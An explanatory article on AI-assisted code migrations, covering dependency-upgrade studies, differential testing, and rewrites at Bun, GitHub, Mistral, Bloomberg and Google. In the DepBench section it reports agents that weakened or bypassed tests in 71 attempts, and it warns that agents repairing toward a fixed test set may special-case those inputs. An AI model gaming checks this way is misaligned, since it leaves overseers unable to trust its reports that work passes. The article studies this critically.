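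Many repairs are small. *Byam* (2025), a study of model-written repairs, draws on a collection of 571 Java updates that each broke a working build. Of these, 243 failed to compile, and the study used 103 of them. Those 103 had a median of three compiler errors in one file, although one update caused 91 errors in 15 files. Because the collection includes only updates that broke the build, success on it is not evidence that a model can notice a change that leaves the build passing.

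Some failures appear only when the program runs. In *Environment-in-the-Loop*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) give the example of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, where a call that works in version 1 can fail in version 2 because the function has new internal restrictions, even though the call looks the same. They argue that an agent should therefore set up a working environment and run the program in it. Running the program would reveal the NumPy error, but it would reveal the shop's new rounding only if a test included an amount ending in exactly half a cent.

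### AIMIGRATE and the difference between versions

A model can update code without first seeing an error. *What a Diff Makes* (Rosenfeld, Kerr and Lundin, 2025) presents AIMIGRATE, a tool that shows the model what changed in the library. The user selects the relevant library files, and the tool produces a diff of their old and new versions. For each file in the user's project, it gives the model the diff and the file and asks for an updated file in the same style. AIMIGRATE does not build or test the result, so a person has to check it.

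The researchers used AIMIGRATE on Typhoidsim, a typhoid simulation built with the Python library Starsim. Version 2 of Starsim renamed many functions and added units of time to values that had been plain numbers. A leftover old name causes an error when the program reaches it, but a wrong unit may not. If an edit labels a yearly infection rate as daily, the simulation could run normally and predict a much larger epidemic.

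Typhoidsim needed 220 changes. One run of AIMIGRATE edited the right place for 144 of them (65%), a second run did so for 140, and the two together covered 176 (80%). Further runs added few. If the runs had missed changes independently, both would have missed about 28 of the same changes, but they missed 44. Some changes were evidently hard for the model every time, so repeated runs could not replace a search by someone who knew the code.

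The first run wrote 104 changes, or 47%, exactly as they appeared in the finished migration. Adding the second, third and fourth runs raised the total to 124, 130 and then 131. This standard is strict, since a different comment or space counts as a failure. But the comparison also favors the tool, because a maintainer produced the finished migration by merging four AIMIGRATE runs and correcting the result. If these were the same four runs, they were partly compared with their own output. The finished migration also contains only the silent changes that the maintainers noticed.

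In a wider trial on three projects, no combination of model and method averaged more than 2.2 passing tests, and Typhoidsim alone has nine tests. A single syntax error could make every test fail. GPT-4o made more correct edits when given the diff than when given either the new versions of the selected library files or just the library's name and version numbers. For a project that used LangChain, however, the edited code passed the most tests when the models were given no extra material, probably because this popular library was already in their training data. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer syntax errors.

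### LADU and the settings that tests don't cover

LADU, a system from J.P. Morgan, tests its own edits, whereas AIMIGRATE leaves testing to its user. *LLM Agents for Automated Dependency Upgrades* (Tawosi, Alamir and colleagues, 2025) describes how LADU divides the work among three agents. A Summary Agent writes one line about each file, class and function. A Control Agent reads these summaries, the project's configuration and any migration guide, then decides which code needs to change. A Code Agent makes the edits. LADU then builds the project, runs the tests and returns any errors to the Control Agent. It stops when the build and tests pass, when the Code Agent reports that it cannot fix the problem, or when the same error has occurred more than three times.

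This stopping rule is weak because unit tests rarely cover deployment settings, which tell a program how to run on the company's servers. Suppose a new version of a framework renames the setting for the number of database connections. If the framework ignores names it doesn't recognize, a company that had set the number to 50 may silently get the default of 10. The tests still pass because they never load the production settings, and customers start to see delays on the first busy day.

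Tawosi and colleagues knew that their tests did not cover these settings, so they also compared LADU's edits with a manual upgrade. They used three artificial projects, each of which moved to a newer version of a Java framework:

| Upgrade | Lines added by hand | Of these, lines LADU added | Lines removed by hand | Of these, lines LADU removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 38 | 13 | 62 | 48 |
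| 3.2 to 3.3 | 50 | 2 | 37 | 5 |
| 3.3 to 3.4 | 23 | 4 | 31 | 5 |

The paper's headline figure, a precision of 71.4%, comes from the middle upgrade, where the developers had also removed five of the seven lines LADU removed. But the developers had removed 37 lines in all, so LADU missed most of them. The measure counts only exact matches, and some of LADU's other edits may have been equally good. Even so, LADU changed three files, while the developers had changed nine. LADU did best on the upgrade with the most thorough migration guide.

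### Agents on updates from real projects

The most informative 2026 test uses updates that developers actually had to repair. Luo and colleagues collected 4,660 pull requests from Dependabot, Renovate and similar bots to which a person had added further changes. They split each one into the new version number, the developer's repair and the updated tests, then ran the project in four states:

| New library version | Developer's repair | Updated tests | Required result |
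|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Pass |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fail |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Only 203 pull requests met all four conditions. In these, the update caused the failure and the repair fixed it. The resulting benchmark, DepBench, gives an agent the old project, an instruction to upgrade, and an hour to finish. The agent never sees the updated tests used to judge the result.

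GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool did best of the ten combinations of model and tool, solving 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). All ten failed on the same 65 tasks. The researchers used the newer GPT-6 Astra to help classify the failures but did not test it as an agent, so current models may do better.

The agent left part of the migration undone in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed attempts. In 31.5%, its code ran but produced the wrong result, and a failure could belong to both groups. The agent weakened or bypassed a test in 71 attempts. Language models assigned these labels, and their initial labels often differed, so the percentages are approximate.

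An agent can fail a DepBench task without breaking anything. One update to a GitLab library for the Go language changed identifiers from `int` to `int64`. Two agents converted the numbers back to `int` in one function and failed the hidden test, which required `int64` throughout. But the library's migration guide explicitly allows this conversion, and on most servers it would lose no data because a Go `int` has 64 bits.

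In another case, the right answer depends on what the project's owners want. The database ArcadeDB uses the Gremlin query engine. When a query added 1 to the largest 64-bit integer, the old version of Gremlin returned a result, but the new version stops with an error. Two agents added code to keep the old behavior, as the existing test required. They failed because ArcadeDB's developers had accepted the new behavior and rewritten the test. A user whose queries relied on the old result might have preferred the agents' version.

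Luo and colleagues then wrote DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions for agents. The agent must read the documentation for the exact new version, list each required edit with its evidence, search the whole project for old uses, and test again after the last edit. With GPT-5.5 as the model, Copilot's score rose from 100 to 115 tasks, and the score of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 99 to 105. Codex's smaller gain could be due to chance.

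DepBench covers silent changes such as Gremlin's as well as failed builds, but it contains only problems that a person noticed and repaired before merging the update. It therefore excludes any bot pull request that passed all its tests and was merged without further edits, even if the update later broke the program.

### When an agent writes the new release

Agents can also cause breaking changes when maintainers use them to write the library itself. *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) gave agents old versions of nine Python packages and descriptions of the next releases. Each agent had to write a series of releases, building on its own earlier code. The benchmark then ran the real packages' tests for both the new features and behavior that had worked before.

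On average, the agents passed 44.8% of the tests for new behavior and broke about one previously passing test for every two new tests they passed. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, passed 60.8% and broke about one for every four. Unlike the repair studies, this one measures whether an agent preserves existing behavior, at least where the package's tests cover it.

More detailed descriptions greatly reduced the number of old tests broken. In one series of releases of pytest, a Python testing tool, Claude Opus 4.7 broke about 12 old tests for every new one it satisfied when it received only a statement of each problem. When the descriptions also included expected results and constraints, it broke about one old test for every seven new ones it satisfied, although its score on new behavior hardly changed. The researchers had derived those constraints from the code of the real next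 release, and a maintainer planning that release would not yet have that code.

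## Checking a rewrite by comparing it with the old program

Engineers who rewrite a program in another language rarely have a complete specification to check the new version against. But the old program still runs, so they can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that rewrites suit AI agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but adds that the program's hidden behavior is "exactly what agents miss". A comparison reveals hidden behavior only if some input triggers it and the engineers compare the output it affects.

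### Recording and comparing outputs

An oracle is a means of judging whether a program's output is right. It may be a specification, a test or, in a rewrite, the old program. Suppose a shop wants to move the program that calculates its delivery charges from Python to Rust. Nobody wrote down all the charging rules, and the engineer who knew them has left.

The shop could write characterization tests that use the old program's charges for a few hundred orders as the expected results. These tests would still work after the shop switched off the old program, but they would cover only the orders that someone chose.

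Differential testing keeps both the old and new versions running. A script generates an order, sends it to each version and reports any difference between the two charges. It can try thousands of orders, including ones a tester might not think of, such as a parcel that weighs nothing. When the charges differ, the script can remove items from the order one at a time as long as the difference remains, leaving the engineer a short example to investigate. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool of this kind that Intel is developing for C programs translated to Rust.

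Both methods need tests that work on either version, but a test that calls a Python function inside the old program cannot run on the Rust version. In its guide to large migrations, Anthropic recommends finding the tests that use the program only from outside, for example by running a command, and rewriting them to run on both versions. Other agents then check that the rewritten tests are as strict as the originals.

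The comparison should also include data that the old program stored. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving the blogging software DasBlog to a newer web framework. Old web addresses and users' existing passwords had to keep working, which a comparison starting from an empty database would not have tested.

### Choosing a tolerance

Prices should match exactly, because a tolerance of one cent would hide most changes in rounding. Scientific results are harder to compare because rounding can make a correct rewrite differ slightly from the original, as with Google's JAX models. For example, in the usual 64-bit floating-point format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

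Engineers deal with this by stating how large a difference they will accept, preferably before they see the results. Even a small tolerance can hide a serious error. Suppose a simulation has 1,000 steps, and the new version multiplies the result of each step by an extra 1.0001. Each step, checked on its own, passes with a tolerance of 0.1%, but the final result is 10.5% too high. Comparing only the final results would reveal the error but not which step caused it, so it is best to compare the individual steps as well.

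### Replaying real requests

The shop could also test with real orders instead of generated ones, so that the test includes the strange orders customers place. The old version answers the customer, while the new version receives a copy of the same order. A script compares the two answers and discards the new version's answer.

The new version must not act on its copy of a request, or the customer might pay twice. Engineers therefore replace the payment service and other outside systems with stand-ins, so the test no longer covers the real connections to them. Both versions also need the same data at the same moment. If a price changes between the two calculations, the answers will differ even if both programs work correctly.

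### Planting faults to test the tests

A comparison that finds no differences may be broken. For instance, a mistake in the script could make it compare the old program's output with itself. Anthropic advises running the tests on the original program to confirm that they pass, then on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail.

A code modernization plug-in for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automates much of this. According to *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026), the plug-in runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and checks that their outputs agree within declared tolerances. It also generates unusual cases and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them, then labels the result "PROVEN", "PARTLY PROVEN" or "NOT PROVEN". Even a "PROVEN" result is based on a limited number of test runs, so it is not a mathematical proof.

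The planted faults should resemble the mistakes that engineers fear. Besides swapping operators, as Hejderup and Gousios did, engineers could reverse the order of a list, reword an error message or add a half-second delay. If the comparison does not detect the delay, it does not cover timing.

### What 10,000 matches show

Suppose the two versions of the delivery program would give different answers for a share p of real orders. If the shop picks n real orders independently and at random, the chance that none of them reveals a difference is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

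(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no differences.

| Matching orders | 95% upper bound on the rate of difference | Affected orders per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
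| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A shop with a million orders a day could therefore see 10,000 perfect matches and still send out 300 wrong charges daily.

The bound holds only if the test orders resemble the ones customers place. Ten thousand orders from March won't reveal a fault that occurs only in September, such as the change from "Sep" to "Sept" in Java's British dates. If the orders all come from the same ten customers, they are not independent, so they provide less evidence than ten thousand independent orders would.

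If a coding agent keeps repairing the new version until all 10,000 orders match, the bound does not apply, because the repairs were made to produce that match. The agent may even have written special cases for some of those orders. Engineers need to test the new version on orders the agent has not seen, and if any fail, they need another unseen set after the repair.

The bound also covers only the outputs the script compares. Scripts often ignore running time, memory use and the wording of errors, because these vary for harmless reasons. Many also sort lists before comparing them. A script that sorted the records in each DNS answer would have missed the change in record order that caused Cloudflare's incident.

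One of Anthropic's own migrations shows how little a short list of tests guarantees. Mike Krieger, who co-leads the company's Labs group, used Claude to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. A script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions, and agents repaired the new one until all seven gave the same output. Even if the seven scenarios had been drawn at random, the new version could still differ from the old on up to 35% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The actual scenarios weren't random, and the agents had already used them to repair the program. Claude then wrote a broader set of tests, ran it on four successive nights and repaired whatever failed. These tests revealed small faults that the seven scenarios had missed.

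### Mistral's port of a reservoir simulator

The French AI company Mistral used a more detailed comparison when it moved 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* describes the program as a physics-heavy reservoir simulator with no test suite and with documentation scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

Before the migration began, Mistral's engineers added code to the Fortran program to save its state at chosen points, and built a test framework to load that state into the C++ version. The two versions' results had to agree at the end and at intermediate points that the operator's reservoir engineers considered critical. Agents then used these tools to check each module as they migrated it. For example, a saved gas density of 42.71834 became the expected value for the corresponding C++ function.

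The migration took three attempts. In the first, which lasted a week, one agent translated each Fortran subroutine on its own. The result worked, but it kept the old program's global variables and jumps, so it was no easier to maintain. In the second, Mistral gave each module a planner, a coder, a tester and a reviewer. The code improved, but the agents sometimes got stuck on a bug with nobody to help. In the third, a person ran the coding, testing and reviewing agents one module at a time and stepped in when they stalled.

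Comparing numerical output could not have shown that the first attempt was badly organized, because badly organized code can still produce the right numbers. The comparison became more useful once agents reorganized the program, because engineers could no longer check the new version against the old one line by line.

Mistral's own code example shows why the choice of checkpoints matters. The Fortran version calculates the gas density in each cell of a grid, using a table of pressures, densities and slopes. It uses the same table row, `IV`, for every cell. The C++ version looks up the row that fits each cell's pressure. Suppose row 1 starts at a pressure of 100 with a density of 80 and a slope of 0.8, row 2 starts at 200 with a density of 150 and a slope of 0.5, and `IV` is 1:

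| Pressure in the cell | Density in the Fortran version | Density in the C++ version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 96 | 96 |
| 220 | 176 | 160 |

Comparing only the first cell would show no difference. The lines are only an illustration, and the real simulator may work differently. It is a customer's internal program, so outsiders cannot look up what broke in it later.

### Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust

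Bun is public, so its faults are easier to trace. Like the older and more widely used Node.js, it runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages and runs tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred, 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to replace 535,496 lines of Zig with Rust. Anthropic, which sells Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's model.

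Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Jarred wanted a mechanical port that changed as little behavior as possible. He spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to matching Zig patterns with Rust ones, then tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the project's peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others only looked for faults in that code.

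The work took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Jarred estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Jarred checked the new code with Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in TypeScript and use Bun from the outside, so they worked on both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.39 million checks. Every test passed on every platform before he merged the new code, and he reports that he skipped or deleted none of them. But developers had written the tests for behavior they already knew about, and the agents had repaired the code until every test passed. The checks are therefore not a random sample of real use, so we can't use the rule of three to put the rate at which the two versions differ below about two in a million.

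### What broke in Bun

The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but worked differently. Jarred explains four of them:

| What the Zig version did | What the Rust version did | What users saw |
|---|---|---|
| Added a file to a list inside an assertion | Left out the whole assertion in release builds | Live page updates failed in some React projects |
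| Ignored the last byte of certain text with an odd number of bytes | Stopped with an error | Bun crashed while reading the text |
| Had room for 8.4 million long file names | Had room for 270,272, because of a leftover placeholder | Large projects crashed |
| Processed color markers before inserting a package name | Processed them afterwards | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

An assertion is a line that checks whether something is true and stops the program if it is not. The one in the first row also did some necessary work. In simplified form, the two versions were:

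```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);  // Rust
```

The Zig program always calls `insertStale`. The Rust compiler removes everything inside `debug_assert!`, including this call, from the release build that users install. Developers who tried the same feature in a debug build saw nothing wrong.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Kelley, the creator of Zig, criticizes "abuse of assertions" in Bun's old code. Piirainen, a Bun user, quotes the remark in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Whether or not the criticism is fair, habits that are harmless in one language can become faults in another.

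Some tests failed because the rewrite had removed a limit of the old program. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old version ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of nested calls. The Rust version needed less stack and read the file successfully, which was an improvement for most users.

After the merge, the team ran Bun's parsers on random inputs day and night. By July they had completed 100 billion runs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Such testing usually checks for crashes, so it would not reveal an extra "r" in a package name unless the script also ran the old version and compared the outputs.

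### Bun after its release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version of Bun on June 17, and Jarred reports that "barely anyone noticed" apart from faster startup. This is useful evidence because Claude Code has many users, but it covers only the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. Writing shortly before the release, Piirainen lists a series of missed release dates starting with July 7 and counts over 5,000 open pull requests. He also argues that the remaining "unsafe" code, in which Rust relaxes its memory checks, undermines the reason for the rewrite. By Jarred's figures, this is about 4% of the code. Piirainen names no particular regression, but his timeline shows that passing the tests took 11 days and the release took much longer. The team also added many features in the meantime.

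Those features make it hard to tell what the rewrite broke. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3, and Willison (2026) noticed that it gave the rewrite little prominence. *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026), which followed 15 days later, reports fixes for another 202. Some of those faults may have come from the port, and others from the new features or the old Zig code.

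エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's record of an upgrade, describes four things that stopped working. The developer confirmed each one by running the same code on versions 1.3.14 and 1.4.4, which is differential testing from the dependent's side. At least one was a deliberate change, in which Bun removed the `writeHeader` function to match Node.js 26. None of the four is clearly a porting mistake, but users whose programs break have to make the same repair either way.

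In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, concludes that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an "extremely robust test suite". Many companies with old code have neither such an engineer nor such a test suite.

### GitHub's move of the Copilot runtime to Rust

*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), written by the engineer who led the work, describes how GitHub replaced the TypeScript runtime piece by piece with 800,000 lines of Rust. The runtime manages conversations, tools and calls to language models for GitHub's AI coding assistant. GitHub wanted a version that other programs could include directly, without also running Node.js.

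GitHub's port of its Copilot runtime from TypeScript to Rust took about 14.5 weeks. According to Engineer's Codex, model use cost around $120,000 and the work took three weeks of Stephen Toub's time. Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests and lists automated tests and human review among the checks. The TypeScript and Rust parts could work together during the port through N-API, an interface that lets JavaScript programs call compiled code. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the port.

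With this method, a failure after a release has fewer possible causes, and engineers can restore one old component without undoing the rest. Users also test each new component in daily work while the team is still porting the others. But the method requires temporary code to connect the two languages, which is why Jarred decided against it for Bun.

Human review was limited here too, because nobody read all 800,000 lines (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). If the 128 pull requests contained all of that code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each.

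The old program was also changing while Toub was porting it. In a passage that Downie quotes, Toub writes that the rest of the team "continued to greatly expand the runtime's capabilities." If a user reported a fault after one of the 135 releases, either the port or the new features could have caused it. To find out which, engineers would need to run the old and new versions of the affected component on the user's input.

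A successful port can also change timing, which few tests compare. Jovanović reports that in GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was three to six times faster as a separate process and six to 21 times faster inside another program, an option that users must switch on. Suppose an editor starts the runtime and then opens its own log file, which used to be ready long before the first reply arrived. If the reply now arrives first, the editor may fail to record it, even though the reply is correct.

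### When the old behavior is a bug

If the old program is wrong, a comparison counts its bug as correct and any repair as a failure. In Mistral's printed example, the C++ version chooses a suitable table row for each cell, which is probably better physics, but a strict comparison would reject it. Bun's port copied an old mistake that could make the program write one place past the end of a list. The Zig version had no check against this on Linux and macOS, but the Rust version did, so it crashed once the smaller limit on file names made it possible to trigger the mistake.

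Against this, dependents may rely on the bug. The standard for TOML, a common format for configuration files, requires quotation marks around text. Bun 1.3 accepted a line without them:

```toml
linker = hoisted
```

エンジニアノート found that a project whose configuration file contained this line would no longer start under Bun 1.4. The old parser didn't follow the standard, but the file had worked, so its owner had no reason to change it.

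Both of Anthropic's projects tried to keep the old behavior during the port, and Krieger counted every change in behavior as a bug. One practical reason is that when a port also corrects mistakes, someone has to decide which differences from the old program are intentional. If agents decide, they may label their own errors as improvements. It is easier to reproduce the old behavior first, confirm that the two versions match, and correct the old program's mistakes in later releases with a warning to users.

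Suppose the shop's old program charges nothing for a parcel of exactly 20 kg, because one rule covers parcels under 20 kg and another covers those over it. The engineers could copy this bug into the new program, tell the shop's owner about it and add the missing charge a month later. If they have to fix it immediately, they can keep a list of approved differences, each with its input, the two outputs and a reason, and have the comparison script ignore only those.

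Some behavior, such as memory leaks and security holes, is not worth keeping even temporarily. After 2,000 builds of a test project in a single process, Bun 1.3.14 was using 6,745 MB of memory, while 1.4 used 609 MB. Probably no program needs that leak, though closing a security hole may still break a dependent. Sometimes a rewrite also has a second program to match. Bun is meant to run programs written for Node.js, so where the old Bun and Node.js disagree, the new version can't match both.

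The missing quotation marks stop the program with an error, but another change in the Japanese developer's list can lose data without one. When three pieces of data were waiting in a stream, a call to `read()` in Bun 1.3.14 returned all three together. In 1.4.4 it returns only the first, so a program that calls it once and carries on will lose the rest. Bun's maintainers can find such a difference by running both versions, but to learn which programs rely on the old result, they need information about how people use Bun.

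## Using production data and gradual release to find hidden dependencies

The maintainers of a public tool such as Bun learn how people use it mainly from bug reports, but a company that runs its own programs can observe them directly. Its servers can record which files each program loads, how quickly it responds and when it crashes. Engineers can use these records, called telemetry, before a migration to find out what a program needs, and during the release to see whether the new version behaves differently.

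### What the source code leaves out

A hypothetical Python program, `price-report`, emails a table of prices to a bank's traders every morning. Its repository contains two scripts, `daily.py` and `backfill.py`, but neither shows whether anyone still runs `backfill.py`. When `daily.py` starts, it reads a settings file on the server and loads the plugin named there, so the plugin's name never appears in the source code. The code also doesn't show which version of Python the servers run, or that the London servers have version 1.5.3 of the data library pandas while the New York ones have 2.1.4.

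Gaps like these are common in old systems. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes codebases whose repositories no longer fully document how the software behaves, because other teams' expectations and the reasons for odd decisions are recorded elsewhere or not at all.

### Bloomberg's comparison of imports and traces

Bloomberg ran into this problem when it changed how it packages Python programs. Programs used to share a set of installed libraries, so a program could use pandas without listing it anywhere. Under the new system, each program has to list its libraries and include its own copies. If the list is incomplete, the program fails, and the old repository may contain no list to copy.

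The pipeline that Corchero and colleagues describe draws on 12 sources of data to build the list. It scans the source code for import statements, the lines that load a library. It also reads startup logs, which show which scripts ran and on which version of Python, and traces of the modules that each program loaded in production. Then it compares the two sets of modules:

| Where the module appears | What the pipeline does with it |
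|---|---|
| In the source and at runtime | Lists it, with the version available to that program in production |
| Only in the source | Passes it to the language model without a version, since the program may need it only sometimes, only in tests or not at all |
| Only at runtime | Leaves it out, since another library usually brought it in |

The pipeline also has to match the module names in import statements to package names, which can differ. In Python, `import yaml` requires the PyYAML package, and `import PIL` requires pillow. Some module names, such as `google`, are shared by many packages. Bloomberg built one company-wide table that maps the modules seen in production to the packages that supply them, so the model doesn't have to infer the mapping for each repository.

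### The invented package under these rules

For `price-report`, the comparison might look like this:

| Module | In the source? | In the traces? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pandas` | Yes | Yes | Listed, with the deployed version |
| `yaml` | Yes | Yes | Listed as PyYAML, with the deployed version |
| `matplotlib` | Yes, in a function that draws a year-end chart | No | Passed to the model without a version |
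| `pytest` | Yes, in the tests | No | Passed to the model without a version |
| `numpy` | No | Yes | Left out |
| `fx_rates`, the plugin | No | Yes | Left out, unless someone intervenes |

Leaving out `numpy` is reasonable because it is installed with pandas as a dependency. But unless its version is pinned elsewhere, the new package may contain a different version from the one on the old servers, which could change the report's figures.

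The same rule gives the wrong answer for `fx_rates`, because no other library requires it. Corchero and colleagues report that the traces revealed dynamically loaded modules and that the pipeline flagged the affected repositories as needing more care. Someone then has to work out which runtime-only modules are plugins.

The model has to work out from the surrounding code that it should keep `matplotlib` and treat `pytest` as a testing tool. If it removes `matplotlib` as dead code, the daily report will run normally until the end of the year and then fail. Relying on the startup logs carries a similar risk. They show `daily.py` running every day and `backfill.py` never running, so the migration keeps only `daily.py` as an entry point. But if `backfill.py` exists to rebuild reports lost in an outage, a few months without a run is weak evidence that the bank doesn't need it.

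London and New York have different versions deployed, so a range such as "pandas 1.5 or later" could work in one place and fail in the other. Corchero and colleagues found that looking up the versions on each cluster (a group of servers) eliminated such failures.

Before opening a pull request, the pipeline applies seven rules based on past mistakes and compares the layout of the new package with the old one. It also runs command-line programs with `--help` before and after the change. `price-report` can print its help text without loading the plugin or drawing a chart, so a mistake with either would appear only after the owners deployed the new version. Owners had merged 31 of the 294 pull requests by the end of June 2026, so few of the pipeline's choices had been shown to work after deployment.

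Bloomberg's team considers the runtime data essential but did not measure its benefit. It bases this judgment on its experience in pilot projects before and after it added the data. The team rejected a controlled comparison because the migrations involved other teams' live products. The model, prompts and checks also changed during the project, often at the same time. A log is almost certainly the best way to learn which Python version runs in production, but the number of failed migrations the logs prevented is unknown. Bloomberg's other large migration, of C++ build files, needed no telemetry because building the program and running its tests checked most of what mattered.

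### Google's move from x86 to Arm

Google also uses production data at the end of a migration, to decide whether to keep a changed program in service. The clearest example is its move to a second kind of processor.

A processor's instruction set is the list of basic operations it can perform. Most of Google's server programs were written for chips with the x86 instruction set. Google now also has its own Axion chips, which use the Arm instruction set. It describes them as up to 60% more energy-efficient than comparable machines in its cloud. Google keeps both kinds of machine, so its programs have to work on both. A compiler can build the same source code for either, but a program may rely on x86 behavior that the programming language does not guarantee.

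Google began with a few very large systems, such as the databases Spanner and Bigtable, and gave each a dedicated team. Ranganathan and Dobson (2025) recall in *At Google, the future is multiarch* that everyone expected trouble with arithmetic, timing and x86-specific instructions. There was some, but less than expected, and one engineer remarked that "the majority of the difficulty was configs and boring stuff."

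Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, analyzed the 38,156 commits (recorded changes to the code) that Google had labeled as part of the move. They gave a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash the commits in groups of 100, had it propose categories, reduced these to 16, and had the model assign each commit to one. The categories fall into four groups:

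| What changed | Commits | Share of commits | Share of changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 378 | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Tests | 1,579 | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| Build, release and server configuration | 33,342 | 87.4% | 27.0% |
| Monitoring, tools, documentation and cleanup | 2,840 | 7.4% | 62.4% |

Another 17 commits fit no category. Commits to files that control building, testing and packaging make up 84% of all commits, and many of them added a single line that enables Arm for a project. The line counts are less informative because 19 trivial commits, such as one that deleted an old tool, account for almost a third of all lines.

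Commit counts measure how often engineers had to change something, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous a problem is. Only 12 commits, changing 49 lines in total, dealt with the order in which processors make changes to memory visible. If one part of a program writes a message and then sets a flag to show that the message is ready, other parts see the two changes in that order on x86, but on Arm they may see the flag first and read an old message. The failure depends on timing, so it may appear once in millions of runs. Christopher and colleagues credit Google's sanitizers, tools that check for such mistakes while a program's tests run, with finding many of them before the move began. The commits also leave out any problems that nobody noticed.

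### Tests that fit x86 too closely

Many tests failed on Arm although the program was correct. Some of them checked that two decimal numbers were exactly equal. For example, if `x` holds 0.1, then `x * 10 - 1` gives exactly 0 when the processor rounds after the multiplication. A compiler for Arm can combine the multiplication and subtraction into one instruction that rounds only at the end, which gives about 0.00000000000000006. A test that requires 0 then fails, but hardly any user would care about the difference.

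Engineers changed the contents of tests in 276 commits. In another 1,303, they changed how tests run on Arm, such as by allowing more time or memory or by excluding a test. Excluding a test is sensible if it covers something that only x86 chips have, but an engineer who excludes one because its failure looks harmless may hide a real difference between x86 and Arm.

Christopher and colleagues also mention a hash function that behaved differently on the two processors. They list it among the cases that require obscure knowledge beyond the code itself, but don't say what depended on it. Such a difference could break a service that runs on both kinds of machine at once. Suppose a shop hashes each customer's number to decide which of ten databases holds the customer's basket. An x86 copy of the program calculates 3 and saves the basket in database 3. An Arm copy calculates 8 for the same customer,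 looks in database 8 and shows an empty basket, and neither copy reports an error.

A test that saves a basket and reads it back would pass on both x86 and Arm, because the same machine does the saving and the reading. Google's main testing system runs only tests that fit on a single machine and make no network calls, so it is unlikely to catch this fault. Some teams have larger tests that use several machines, but those could catch it only if they included both types of processor.

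### Running the tests on both processors

Google tested its programs on Arm before asking the owners for anything. *Taming the Variants* (Henderson, Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's testing system automatically copies each project's test settings and adds the instruction to build for Arm. The copy first runs in "shadow" mode, without notifying the owners. Once every test passes, the project becomes eligible for an Arm release, which usually takes one more line in a settings file.

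Running every test on both processors would have cost too much. After a project adopts Arm, Google now guarantees only that each test runs on one of the two processors in the frequent test cycles, and it runs the skipped combinations before a release. *Multiarch Testing at Google*, a summary of a company talk, justifies this on the grounds that most bugs are not specific to one processor. For projects on Google's managed release system, the tests left until just before release fail in fewer than 0.1% of attempts to put a program into production, which supports this reasoning. The method saves about 25% of the computing cost, but about four more faults a day take over 12 hours to detect.

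This is good evidence that tests that pass on one processor nearly always pass on the other. To catch problems the tests miss, Google also tries each program in production before it trusts the Arm version.

### CogniPort and the repair of failed tests

When a build or test fails on Arm, Google can give the error to an agent called CogniPort. An outer loop checks the state of the code and calls one of two inner loops, one for repairing builds and one for repairing tests. Each inner loop edits the code and tries again until the build or test succeeds, the loop reaches its step limit, or the model ends the attempt.

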